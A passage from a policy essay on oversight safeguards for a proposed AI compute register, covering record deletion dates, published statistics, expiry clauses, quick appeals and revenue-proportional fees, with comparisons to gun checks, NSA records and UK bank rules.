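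Setting a deletion date for records prevents officials from finding new uses for them after that date. When an American passes the background check to buy a gun, the government must destroy the identifying details within 24 hours. A compute register would need to keep entries for longer, since the harm from a model may appear years after its training. A court can also override a deletion date. In 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and others were suing it over copyright.

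Published counts of entries, searches, refusals and convictions would show whether a register was expanding without results. Figures on who had to wait, by company size, would also reveal any advantage for established firms. Bank reports might have been better designed if agencies had consistently told banks which ones were useful. Such statistics need not identify anyone, so there is little excuse for withholding them. The NSA could publish how many models it has stopped.

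*Expiry clauses.* An expiry date makes the legislature reconsider a power that has grown, and requires those who want to keep it to justify it. Expiry clauses can take a long time to work. The provision that the NSA used for bulk telephone records was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until March 2020. Expiry dates are more useful when statistics are also published, since legislators with no evidence tend to renew existing powers.

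Appeal is the main check on officials who favour or punish particular people, and it also helps people whom a nervous company has turned away. To appeal, people need to know the reasons for the decision, and the process has to be quick. For accounts opened since April 2026, British banks must usually explain a closure and give 90 days' notice, with exceptions for suspected crime. An AI company might instead have to decide an appeal within two weeks, with the case reviewed by a person who had no part in the first decision.

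None of these does much to reduce the advantage of established firms, and warrants and appeals may increase it, because large companies can afford better lawyers. The remedy has to be in the rule itself, which can exempt small customers, provide a free standard form, and charge fees in proportion to revenue. With proportional fees, a company with 1% of the group's revenue would pay $100,000 of a $10 million bill, instead of the $1.25 million it would pay if eight companies split the bill equally.
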